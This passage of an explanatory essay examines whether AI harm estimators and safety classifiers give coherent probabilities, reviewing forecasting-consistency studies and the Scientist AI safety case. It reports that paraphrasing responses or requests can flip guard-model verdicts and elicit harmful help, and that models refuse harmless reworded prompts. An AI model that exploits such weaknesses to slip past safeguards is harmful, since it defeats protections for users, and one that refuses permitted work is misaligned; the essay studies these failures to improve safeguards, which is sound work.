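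Hypotheses take the place of traders, and each one recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent needs evidence for ignoring it. To get this evidence, the agent sometimes follows the hypothesis's recommendation and keeps a running total of the reward received minus the reward promised, which has to fall without limit.

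Suppose that refusing a request always earns 0.92, while answering earns 1 if no harm follows and 0 if it does. Answering then has the higher expected reward exactly when the probability of harm is below 8%, which matches the refusal threshold. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option always guarantees a certain reward, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average. Since refusals earn exactly 0.92, the agent's answers must also average at least 0.92 in the long run, provided it continues to answer a steady share of requests. At most 8% of those answers then lead to harm.

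This guarantee is closer to what designers want than a guarantee about prices, and it doesn't require the agent to be coherent. But it still concerns averages in the limit. The theory also allows no outcome worse than a reward of 0, so one catastrophe counts for no more than one minor harm. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell us the best way to use a fixed amount of computation, such as ten hours on a particular machine, on any given problem. They ask only that the agent learn over many decisions. For example, a rational agent in their sense must eventually bet at even odds on remote binary digits of pi, but it can start with other odds.

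The need to test hypotheses creates a more serious problem for safeguards. The hypothesis "answer every request and earn 1" predicts a higher reward than the agent does whenever the agent expects to earn only 0.92 from refusing, so the agent has to keep testing it. Each harmless test leaves the hypothesis's total unchanged, and each harmful one lowers it by 1. The total can therefore fall without limit only if the agent gives infinitely many harmful answers. The tests can never stop, though they can become increasingly rare, which keeps the average reward high.

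Designers could exclude this hypothesis from the set the agent considers, since the theory works for any set they choose. But they would have to decide in advance, without guidance from the theory, which kinds of advice are too dangerous to try. A logical inductor avoids this difficulty on purely logical questions, because a proof can refute a trader's bet without anyone running the program that erases the disk.

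## How incoherent are the probabilities that language models state?

Researchers have mostly tested the coherence of language models on forecasts, because it is easy to write logically related questions about elections or stock prices and to check the answers later. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 one-sentence forecasting questions and found that both models broke simple rules, such as that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. A year later, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that language models' probabilities are incoherent in ways similar to people's.

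*Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes that people's probabilities for a claim and its opposite add up to about 100%, but their probabilities for three or more possibilities that cover every case add up to more than 100%. It also notes that people judge an event more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. The estimates for the stolen access code follow the same pattern, since the separate estimates for the two routes add up to 9%, but the estimate for either route happening is 6%.

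### Ten rules for forecasters

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight models from that year against ten rules of probability. They generated groups of related questions and asked the model each question separately. A model's answers to a group fail if a bettor could use them to guarantee at least as much profit as they could make against someone who gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, often failed.

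| Rule | Failures, prediction-market questions | Failures, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| An event is at most as likely as anything it implies | 27% | 18% |
| A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 65% | 57% |

The third rule probably looks easier because it is an inequality, which many careless pairs of numbers satisfy by luck.

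The test is stricter at low probabilities, where harm estimates usually lie. By its formula, a model that gives 8% for one wording of a question fails if it gives less than about 3.5% or more than about 14% for the other. Gemini's answers of 3% and 10% about deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan would exceed the test's limit by a factor of two.

Models that broke fewer rules also tended to forecast better. The correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and on how Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency. The correlation for individual rules varied widely. The best predictor of accuracy was consistency with the rule that the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, which a forecaster can satisfy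 by always answering 50%, the correlation was negative on the news questions.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that forecasting systems built on language models still commonly break elementary rules when they receive each question on its own, such as the rule that a candidate cannot be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the law of total probability. Under this law, a claim's probability is a weighted average of its probability if a second claim is true and its probability if that second claim is false. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models. Persistent incoherence was limited to particular items, was unrelated to how long a model reasoned, and was a sign that the answer was wrong.

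### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar calculated the arbitrage profit over a whole fixed list of events, instead of checking one rule at a time. They drew 100 pairs of a stock and a date from August to December 2025. For each pair, they showed a model the stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of one, and asked about the next day's return. Cut-offs at minus one, zero and one divide the possible returns into four ranges. Combining these ranges gives 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. The model answered each question in a separate session, as it would if the questions came from different users.

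The researchers tested 15 models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three companies have since released newer models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, produced 345,500 of the study's 365,100 answers. The researchers used it for all their follow-up experiments.

GPT-OSS-120B was also the most coherent of the 15 models, with a mean arbitrage profit of 0.002, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199. The profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent set, so on average GPT-OSS-120B's answers can be made coherent by moving each one by at most about 0.2 percentage points. For Mistral Small 3.2, at least one answer has to move by about 20 points. Even GPT-OSS-120B had a profit of 0.01 or more on 6 of the 100 stock-days. The models gave their answers to four decimal places,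 so rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

Accuracy varied far less. All 15 models had Brier scores (the average squared error) between 0.197 and 0.216. The task leaves little room for skill. If returns followed a bell curve, someone who quoted the curve's frequencies for all 14 events would expect a score of about 0.205.

The more coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of this link is mathematically necessary, because moving incoherent answers to the nearest coherent set always reduces their squared error. For Mistral Small 3.2, this change would have improved the average score by at least $0.199^2/14 \approx 0.003$ whatever the stocks did, which is about a seventh of the gap between the best and worst models. The rest of the link may exist because better models give less noisy numbers, but 15 models on one task are too little evidence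 to tell.

Logical links between questions made the answers worse. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks, adding 16 questions about both stocks together raised the profit by 0.0024. A longer list can raise the profit by itself, so they also compared lists of equal length in which the joint questions either did or did not add up to one of the single-stock questions. The profit was about 0.001 higher when they did. In the same comparison with two days instead of two stocks, it was about 0.002 higher.

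### Remarks, repeats and grouped questions

Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. The researchers added a short note from the person asking, such as one mentioning that morning's coffee or a phone battery at 70%. Most of the seven notes significantly increased incoherence, and the worst raised it by an order of magnitude. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the asker admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%.

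A hunch of this kind can make the answers incoherent as well as biased. If the same note accompanies a question about an event and a question about its opposite, it may pull both answers towards 70%, although they should add up to 100%. Real requests to a chatbot often contain such remarks, so a harm estimator that takes the whole request as input is exposed to them too.

Giving the model useful information did not reliably make its probabilities more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent when told how often recent returns had fallen in each range, but much less coherent when told to count those frequencies itself and then apply its judgement. Adding a news headline about the company also made it less coherent.

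Averaging five answers to the same question brought only a small gain, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five attempts. The model mostly repeated the same incoherent probabilities, so a designer who checks an estimator by running it again would be falsely reassured by the agreement.

Asking all 14 questions in one query almost eliminated the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Pairing each event with its opposite also reduced incoherence, while pairing events with a looser logical relation increased it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) similarly reports that most models on the forecasting platform Prophet Arena did very well on consistency among the outcomes listed for a single event.

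These results suggest that the models can follow the rules when all the related questions appear together. But GPT-OSS-120B was already the most coherent model, and nobody ran the grouped version on the others. A model's answers could also be coherent within each query but differ between queries, and a bettor could profit from the difference.

Dividing the questions among several models carries a similar risk. In examples from *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), each model gave the probability of a different outcome, and the outcomes together covered every case. The totals ranged from about 71% for the number of global health emergencies declared in 2026 to about 134% for which party wins the New York governorship. With three outcomes, a total of 134% gives an arbitrage profit of 0.11.

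### Coherent in one format, incoherent across two

Dragonevskiy measured incoherence in small open models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) in an experiment called E-A0. He read each model's probability of answering "yes" or "true" directly from its output instead of asking it for a number. He used 600 groups of related statements, some about real facts and some about invented people and objects, and put the questions in several formats. Before the experiment, he decided to abandon his research programme if the median profit was below 0.05 for every model, since models that coherent would not need his training method.

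It was below 0.05 for all of them. But he found much larger gaps when he compared a model's answers to the same statement in two formats, a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question.

| Model | Median profit within a format | Mean profit across two formats | Statements with profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4% |
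| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

Such a bet takes two contracts, so the profit is half the gap between the two answers. The average gap was therefore about 30 percentage points for the smallest model and 13 for the largest. The last column gives the share of statements whose two answers were more than 50 points apart.

The comparison across formats is weaker evidence than the original test, because Dragonevskiy made it only after the test had failed. The two formats also differ in language, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the format. Reading probabilities from a model's output is also error-prone. In the first run, one answer option began like the Russian word for "true", which reversed the answers, so he had to discard the run.

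The near-zero medians for the larger Qwen models are less impressive than they look, because a model that is certain about everything automatically satisfies many of the rules, much like the estimator with a single imagined world. Dragonevskiy later scored how far each probability was from 50%, on a scale from 0 at 50% to 1 at complete certainty. The 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 1 almost everywhere. Its tenth percentile was never below 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 5% or 95%.

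This certainty does not keep the model coherent when it lacks the facts. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent on capital cities and people's ages. But the median profit from pairs of opposite or reworded statements was 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers, where the maximum is 0.5. For a typical pair of opposites on these topics, the model was either nearly certain that both were true or nearly certain that both were false. SmolLM3, however, was confident about real things and hesitant about invented ones, so extreme confidence may be a feature of the Qwen family rather than an effect of size.

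### Why perfect training on text can produce incoherence

Dragonevskiy also proved that a model can be incoherent across styles because it has learned its training text perfectly. Language models first learn to predict text, and training rewards them for giving high probability to the words that come next. The best possible predictor gives each continuation a probability equal to its frequency after the preceding text.

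Suppose half of the people who wrote a body of text believe a certain cleaning mixture gives off toxic gas, and the other half believe it doesn't. The believers write 80% of their texts in a technical style and 20% in a chatty one, and the doubters do the reverse. Believers therefore wrote 80% of the technical texts and 20% of the chatty ones. So a perfect predictor of this text assigns "toxic" a probability of 80% when the question is in a technical style and 20% when it is in a chatty one.

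More generally, let $(1+\rho)/2$ be the share of each group's texts that are in its favourite style. For the claim $\varphi$ in the two styles $c_1$ and $c_2$, the perfect predictor's probabilities are

$$q(\varphi; c_1) = \frac{1+\rho}{2}, \qquad q(\varphi; c_2) = \frac{1-\rho}{2}.$$

A bettor who trades one style against the other gains $\rho$ whether or not the mixture is toxic. In the example, the gain is 60 cents on a pair of contracts, or 30 cents per euro staked. More data or a larger model would only bring the predictor closer to these numbers.

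In this body of text, an author's style is evidence of what the author believes, so one can object that the predictor is reasoning correctly. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but answers that people who use the finished system choose their own style, and their choice has no bearing on whether the mixture is toxic. Training a model to predict text rewards only good imitation of many authors, which is a different goal from holding a single stable opinion.

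The theorem covers only this prediction stage. Developers then train their models in other ways, for example on human ratings, and the theorem does not establish how much of the gap remains afterwards. It also predicts no gap where style and opinion are unrelated. The gaps between formats in E-A0 fit the theorem but do not test it, since the formats could affect a small model for many other reasons.

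### Do harm scores survive rewording?

Several recent studies test safety classifiers directly. The clearest evidence comes from rewording the question the classifier is asked while keeping the material it judges the same, because the correct answer should then stay the same too. Weng, Li and Martin (*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, 2026) wrote 15 versions of the question "is this unsafe?" and recorded the probability that each of seven open models that read images and text gave to "unsafe".

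For a given input, the standard deviation across the 15 versions averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and the test set. Even 0.16 is twice the 8% refusal threshold in the earlier examples. The models also made more mistakes on the inputs whose scores varied most. On a logarithmic score, the typical version did worse than answering 50% every time, for every model and both test sets. Averaging the 15 versions gave a better score than the best single version in 13 of 14 cases, whereas Andrews and Sarkar got only a small gain from repeating one wording. This difference suggests that much of the error depends on the wording and not on chance.

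In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) found a similar effect in a larger model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' responses to 400 harmful requests under 12 sets of instructions that all defined harm the same way. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Changing only the surface wording moved this share by up to 20.1 percentage points.

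The effect depended heavily on the subject. The share judged harmful changed by 39.6 points for copyright, where people also disagree about what counts as harm, but by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and not at all for harassment. The 4.3-point change is still large relative to an average of 5.5%. Decisions about ordinary content are more stable. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two models kept the same decision on 95% and 96% of randomly chosen posts as the instructions became more detailed, though few random posts are likely to be borderline.

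Other studies reword the material that the classifier judges. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open guard models, which are small models that screen a chatbot's responses. When a guard model was confident that a response was safe, a paraphrase changed the verdict less than 1% of the time. When it was confident that a response was unsafe, it judged at least one paraphrase safe in 36% to 75% of cases. Such reversals could let harmful responses through, but the figures are rough. Percentages such as 50 and 75 suggest that the models confidently judged few responses unsafe, and a small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept their meaning.

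High agreement can also be misleading when nearly every response gets the same verdict. A judge that calls 1% of responses unsafe at random, and the rest safe, will agree with itself about 98% of the time. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested six language models as judges of advice on matters such as credit and hiring. The models' safety verdicts on reworded responses matched 78% to 99% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.08 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Some of the rewordings made the advice more enthusiastic or more cautious, which might have justified a different verdict.

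Rewording the user's request is a weaker test of coherence, because the wording can be evidence about who is asking. A pharmacist and a teenager may ask for the same fact in different words, and the risk of answering them may differ. But someone with bad intentions can imitate the pharmacist, so a safeguard cannot rely much on wording.

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured whether chatbots trained to refuse gave harmful help, and did not use harm scores. They gave five models 370 harmful requests, each worded in five forms. The average rate of harmful help barely changed from form to form, and no kind of rewording was the most dangerous for every model. But for 5% to 13% of the requests, a model that had responded safely to the original gave harmful help on at least one other form. When the researchers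 repeated the original wording with the models' randomness set to zero, none of the 370 verdicts changed for either of the two models they checked.

A model can also change its decision when the same prompt is repeated with randomness turned on. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) varied the random seed and the level of randomness for four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and even the most stable model changed its decision on 18.4% of prompts.

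Models also respond inconsistently to harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues found that when harmless prompts that a model had answered were put in another form, it refused 6% to 18% of them. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a set of about 10,000 prompts to test for this failure, and found that stricter models were not always less consistent. Adjusting a system's refusal threshold may therefore change how often it refuses without making its refusals more consistent.

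### How far do the forecasting results carry over?

The studies of harm scores test only whether the scores stay consistent across paraphrases. None of them asked a model for the probability of harm by one route, by a second route, and by either. Most also asked for a verdict on a piece of text rather than the probability that an answer would lead to a death or a theft. The closest evidence we have on the other rules of probability comes from forecasts.

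The same kinds of error probably occur in harm estimates. A harm estimator that answers each question separately works like the models that forecast stock returns, and both kinds of study found that wording matters a great deal. The size of the errors does not carry over, and there are reasons to expect larger ones for harm. The stock questions came with 60 past returns from which a model could calculate sensible frequencies, while a new kind of attack has no such record. In E-A0, the largest model was most incoherent on subjects where it lacked knowledge.

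Harm estimates are also usually low, which keeps the arbitrage profit small even when the estimates disagree badly. If every estimate on a list of possible harms is at most 1%, changing them all to zero makes them coherent, so the profit cannot exceed 0.01. In the example of 100 ways to misuse a stolen password, the separate estimates add up to ten times the overall one, yet the arbitrage profit is about 0.0045. That is roughly twice the average for the most coherent model on stock returns, so an auditor who looked only at the profit would rate the estimator highly.

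## What do the safety arguments for the Scientist AI assume about coherence?

Unlike the language models in these tests, the Scientist AI is meant to estimate harm accurately. Its designers have published two mathematical arguments for relying on its estimates. The 2024 argument assumes an oracle that computes Bayesian posteriors exactly, so its probabilities are fully coherent. The 2026 argument allows for a neural network whose probabilities are only approximately right.

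### The most cautious plausible theory

Several theories about the world can fit the same data and disagree about whether an action is dangerous. In their 2024 paper on the oracle, Bengio and colleagues compare these theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the others can outweigh the member who is right. If it uses the highest estimate, the true probability of harm cannot exceed it, but one very pessimistic member can block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore take into account how plausible each theory is.

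Suppose someone asks for help with a stolen access code, and the oracle considers three theories.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm if the system answers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank has cancelled the code | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| The code works, but the bank is watching | 25% | 6% | 1.5% |
| The code works and nobody is watching | 5% | 60% | 3.0% |

The average estimate is the sum of the products, 5.2%. With a refusal threshold of 8%, a system that used this average would answer, even though the risk is 60% if the third theory is true. The paper's rule for independent data instead uses the estimate of the theory with the largest product, which is the third, so the estimate is 60% and the system refuses.

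To see why this works, let $w(\tau)$ be the posterior probability of a theory $\tau$, and $h(\tau)$ the probability of harm according to it. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory and $\tilde\tau$ the one with the largest product. Once the true theory has the highest posterior probability,

$$w(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; w(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; w(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*).$$

Dividing by $w(\tau^*)$ gives $h(\tilde\tau) \ge h(\tau^*)$, so the rule never underestimates the risk from then on.

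The true theory is certain to rank first eventually if the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the set of theories is countable, no two theories are identical, and the true one has a prior above zero. The theorem does not specify how long this takes, and the rule can fail before then. If the third theory were true but had a posterior of only 2%, its product would be 1.2%, so the rule would use the second theory's 6% and the system would answer.

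The true theory also has to be among those the oracle considers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an oracle with only two theories, one that favours heads and one that favours tails by the same amount. The oracle assigns nearly all its probability to one theory, then to the other, and keeps switching forever.

### Dropping the assumption of independence

Real requests are not independent draws, since users react to earlier answers. A second bound drops this assumption and relies on how the true theory's posterior probability $w_t$ changes over time. When a new observation $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies $1/w_t$ by $P_{\text{mix}}(z)/P^*(z)$, where $P^*$ is the true theory's probability for $z$ and $P_{\text{mix}}$ is the average over all theories. The expected value of this factor is

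$$\sum_z P^*(z)\,\frac{P_{\text{mix}}(z)}{P^*(z)} \;\le\; 1,$$

so $1/w_t$ does not rise on average. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that such a quantity ever grows to $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. For example, if the true theory has a prior of 10%, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.5%.

The oracle can therefore keep a shortlist that probably always contains the true theory. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays on the shortlist with probability at least $1-\delta$. As long as it does, the highest estimate of harm on the shortlist is at least as high as the true risk. In the table,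 an $\alpha$ of 4% keeps all three theories, and the system refuses. An $\alpha$ of 10% drops the third theory, which leaves 6% as the highest estimate, and the system answers.

If the true theory is on the shortlist, this guarantee holds for all requests at once, so the highest estimate is not too low even for a request that a hostile user picks after studying the system.

A small $\alpha$ also protects against some faults in the data. As long as incident records are accurate, the theory that predicts harm and the theory that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well. A long enough shortlist keeps both, so the oracle can still predict that tampering with the records would be harmful.

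However, the required $\alpha$ can be extremely small. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests a prior that halves with each extra bit needed to write a theory down. A theory of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, would have a prior of around $10^{-301}$. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ would have to be below about $10^{-302}$, so the shortlist would include almost every theory that the data have not completely ruled out. Some of those theories predict harm from harmless actions, and Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem.

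The highest estimates from a shortlist of theories need not be coherent. Suppose two theories remain for the single-use access code. One assigns a 4% probability to harm by route A and 2% to harm by route B, and the other assigns 1% and 5%. Both assign 6% to harm by either route, so the highest estimates are 4%, 5% and 6%. A bettor could exploit these same three numbers, yet each is a valid upper limit on the risk if one of the two theories is true. An auditor who tested only the system's final numbers for coherence would reject a sound safeguard. The test makes sense for each theory's own probabilities, or for their average.

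### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tried these rules in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten slot-machine arms. Each arm has a known list of ten features, each present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features pay. Each payout is the number of paying features the arm has, plus random noise that averages zero. The agent prefers arms with high payouts, but a payout above a limit makes the machine explode and ends the game. There are only 1,024 possible hidden lists, so a computer can calculate the exact posterior.

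The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each safeguard and threshold. A safeguard with access to the hidden list prevented nearly all explosions when its threshold was strict, but not when it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk, because 25 turns at 10% each give a 93% chance of an explosion. A safeguard that used the average over the posterior also prevented explosions at strict thresholds and allowed many at looser ones.

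The shortlist's performance depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked few actions and the machine often exploded. At values in between, the shortlist did about as well as the average over the posterior.

Each theory had a prior of 1 in 1,024, so the theorem guarantees 95% confidence only if $\alpha$ is below about 1 in 20,000, and it guarantees nothing once $\alpha$ exceeds 1 in 1,024. With larger values of $\alpha$, the shortlist still overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem required, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually led to an underestimate, so the good overall record did not reveal the failures on the actions that mattered most.

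### If the posterior is only approximate

The oracle's guarantees depend on an exact posterior, which is far too hard to compute for a realistic set of theories. Bengio proposes training a neural network to approximate it and distinguishes three errors the network may make: including a false theory, getting a probability slightly wrong, or missing a plausible theory. A false theory can only make the safeguard too cautious, and more training can correct slightly wrong probabilities.

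The dangerous error is giving a theory too low a posterior. If the network gave the third theory in the table a posterior of 0.1% instead of 5%, its product would fall to 0.06%. The rule would then use the second theory's 6%, and the system would answer. The error is also hard to detect by sampling theories from the network, because the network rarely produces theories to which it assigns low probability.

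Bengio suggests searching more widely and including every theory in the scientific literature, so that the network misses only theories that people have missed too. That should help with known dangers, but less with a kind of attack that nobody has described.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that more computing power can bring the approximation closer to the posterior even without new data. But the shortlist is much harder to approximate than the posterior, and an approximation that is good on average loses the exact shortlist's protection against every possible request. Bengio leaves open how designers could stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimates.

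### A Predictor that is never quite coherent

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal safety case for the Scientist AI's Predictor. The paper describes the network's own fast estimates as potentially incoherent. The Bayesian posterior is still the target, but the argument does not assume that anything can compute it.

LawZero's researchers accept that the Predictor will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution. One reason is that its answers lie strictly between 0 and 1, which keeps the training calculations well behaved. It therefore cannot give a logical truth the probability of 1 that coherence requires.

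The Predictor also doesn't have to recognize everything that follows from the data, such as whether a deterministic program will erase a disk. The safety case treats such gaps as approximation errors that more computation should reduce.

Even the target posterior does not guarantee every kind of coherence between sentences. The safety case gives each natural-language statement its own true-or-false variable. The posterior automatically obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", but it has to learn from data that two differently worded sentences make the same claim. LawZero's researchers expect it to do so because one shared meaning explains paraphrases, translations and measurements more compactly than many separate ones. They present this as an assumption and propose testing it by checking whether the Predictor's answers change when a statement is paraphrased or translated.

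Besides its fast estimates, the Predictor can give slower ones with the help of a second model, the Explainer, which proposes statements $z$ that might help to explain the case. The Predictor draws truth values for these statements from its own probabilities, estimates the answer given each draw, and averages the results:

$$Q(y \mid x) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} Q(y \mid x, z_k).$$

Suppose the fast estimate of harm from the access code is 4%. The Explainer proposes the statement "the code still works". The Predictor gives this statement a 50% probability and puts the risk of harm at 18% if it is true and 2% if it is false. The slow estimate is the average, about 10%, so a system with an 8% threshold would answer on the fast estimate and refuse on the slow one. In a coherent system, the two estimates would match. With 64 draws, random sampling error accounts for only about one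 percentage point of the difference.

The slower estimate may be wrong, because it depends on the 50%, the 18% and the 2%, any of which may be wrong. The Explainer may also propose a different statement when someone rewords the request, so the slower estimates for the two wordings can be incoherent with each other.

LawZero's researchers argue that reasoning in explicit steps discourages dishonest answers, because if the steps don't support the conclusion, the probabilities along the way are inconsistent, and training penalizes this. The size of the penalty depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, an error of 5 percentage points in one step adds a penalty of 0.0025, but errors of half a point in each of ten steps add only 0.00025 in total. Squared error therefore discourages one large inconsistency much more than many small ones that lead to the same wrong conclusion.

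### Comparing an answer with silence

The Scientist AI's refusal rule compares two probabilities of harm, $p_{\text{release}}$ if the system releases its answer and $p_{\text{withhold}}$ if it doesn't. It measures the difference in log-odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The system withholds the answer if

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}} \;-\; \ln\frac{p_{\text{withhold}}}{1-p_{\text{withhold}}} \;\ge\; \theta,$$

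where $\theta$ is a limit set by the designers. If harm has a 1% chance anyway, a threshold of 8% corresponds to a $\theta$ of about 2.15. The table shows what the system does with a stricter limit of 0.5.

| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Added risk | Increase in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 2 points | 0.12 | answer |
| 1% | 8% | 7 points | 2.15 | withhold |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 points | 2.30 | withhold |

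The first answer adds about 22 times as much risk as the third, but the system releases the first and withholds the third. Log-odds measure proportional changes, so the rule allows a larger increase in the probability of a harm that is already likely than of a rare one. Designers who care about the expected number of victims might prefer to compare the probabilities directly.

If an imperfect Predictor underestimates the odds of harm by the same factor in two cases, comparing the estimates cancels the error, but errors that affect only one estimate remain. Gemini gave 3% and 10% for two wordings of the same claim about a conflict, a difference of 1.28 in log-odds, which is more than twice the limit in the table.

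Low probabilities make this worse. Estimates of 0.1% and 0.2% for the same claim allow an arbitrage profit of only 0.0005, but they differ by 0.69 in log-odds. An incoherence that looks negligible to an auditor could therefore determine whether the system answers.

The rule is based on what would happen if the system released the answer, so it avoids the paradox of a request that is harmful only when the system answers it. When a prediction can affect the world, such as a public forecast that a bank will fail, the number released should also match the Predictor's estimate after it accounts for the effect of publication. Several numbers may meet this condition, or none may. The code around the Predictor then has to choose, using rules that people can inspect.

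The comparison assumes that not answering is the safer option. LawZero's researchers say that cases where withholding an answer could be dangerous need a separate analysis. A request for first aid would be an example.

### How close to the posterior is close enough?

The safety case's main requirement for accuracy is epistemic caution, which means that the Predictor should rarely be confident when the posterior is not. For a level $\rho$ between 0 and 1, a query counts as a failure if

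$$Q < \tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ and } \ P > \rho, \qquad\text{or}\qquad Q > 1-\tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ and } \ P < 1-\rho,$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate and $P$ the posterior probability. With $\rho$ at 10%, for example, an estimate of 4% is a failure if the posterior is 30%. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, at every level, the share of failures among the queries it receives in use tends to zero as training continues.

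This definition excludes some errors that matter for refusals. An underestimate can count as a failure only if the posterior is more than twice the estimate. If the Predictor returns 5% for a request with a posterior of 9%, a system with an 8% refusal threshold wrongly answers the request, but this does not count as a failure at any level.

LawZero's researchers prove that the Predictor becomes epistemically cautious, but they rely on a stronger assumption. They assume that there is an error bound $\delta_t$ that shrinks to zero as training time $t$ grows, and that the share of queries with a larger error also shrinks to zero:

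$$\lambda\bigl(\,|Q_t - P| > \delta_t\,\bigr) \to 0.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the distribution of queries in use. The proof is that every failure at level $\rho$ involves an error of more than $\rho/2$, so once $\delta_t$ is below $\rho/2$, failures are at least as rare as errors larger than $\delta_t$. The difficult part is the assumption, which the safety case does not derive from any particular training method.

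The assumption implies that the Predictor is nearly coherent most of the time. If every estimate in a group of related questions is within $\delta$ of a coherent posterior, the arbitrage profit for the group is at most $\delta$, because the profit is the distance to the nearest coherent set of estimates. An auditor can therefore refute a claimed error bound by finding a profit larger than the bound. If two wordings make the same claim under the posterior, estimates of 3% and 10% give a profit of 0.035, so at least one estimate is wrong by at least 3.5 percentage points.

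### The margin rule and its limits

Designers can use an error bound to choose a safety margin. Suppose they want the system to answer only when the posterior probability of harm is below 5%, and they know that its estimate is within 2 percentage points of the posterior. The system should then refuse whenever the estimate is 3% or higher, because the posterior could be 5% or more. Any lower estimate guarantees that the posterior is below 5%.

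Because of the margin, the system may refuse a request with a posterior of only 1%, since the Predictor could estimate it at 3%. If the error bound were 5 percentage points or more, the system would have to refuse everything. For a grave harm with a limit of 0.01%, it would have to refuse everything unless the error were smaller than 0.01 points. On stock returns, the largest error per list averaged at least 0.2 points, even for GPT-OSS-120B.

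A margin is harder to apply to the Scientist AI's comparison of log-odds. If the error bound is 2 percentage points, an estimated 1% risk of harm from withholding an answer is consistent with a posterior of zero, where the log-odds are infinitely low, so no finite margin is large enough. The safety case avoids infinite values by raising every probability below some small floor to the floor. But with a floor of 0.1%, for instance, the rule would treat an answer that raised the risk from 0.0001% to 0.09% as adding no risk.

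LawZero's researchers answer the objection that exact Bayesian inference is intractable by saying that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computation. Before then, they would use the Explainer to reduce errors, add conservative margins, and withhold answers when uncertainty is large. These measures are sensible if designers know the size of the error, but designers cannot measure it by comparing the Predictor with the posterior, because the posterior is too hard to compute. The safety case leaves estimating this error to future work.

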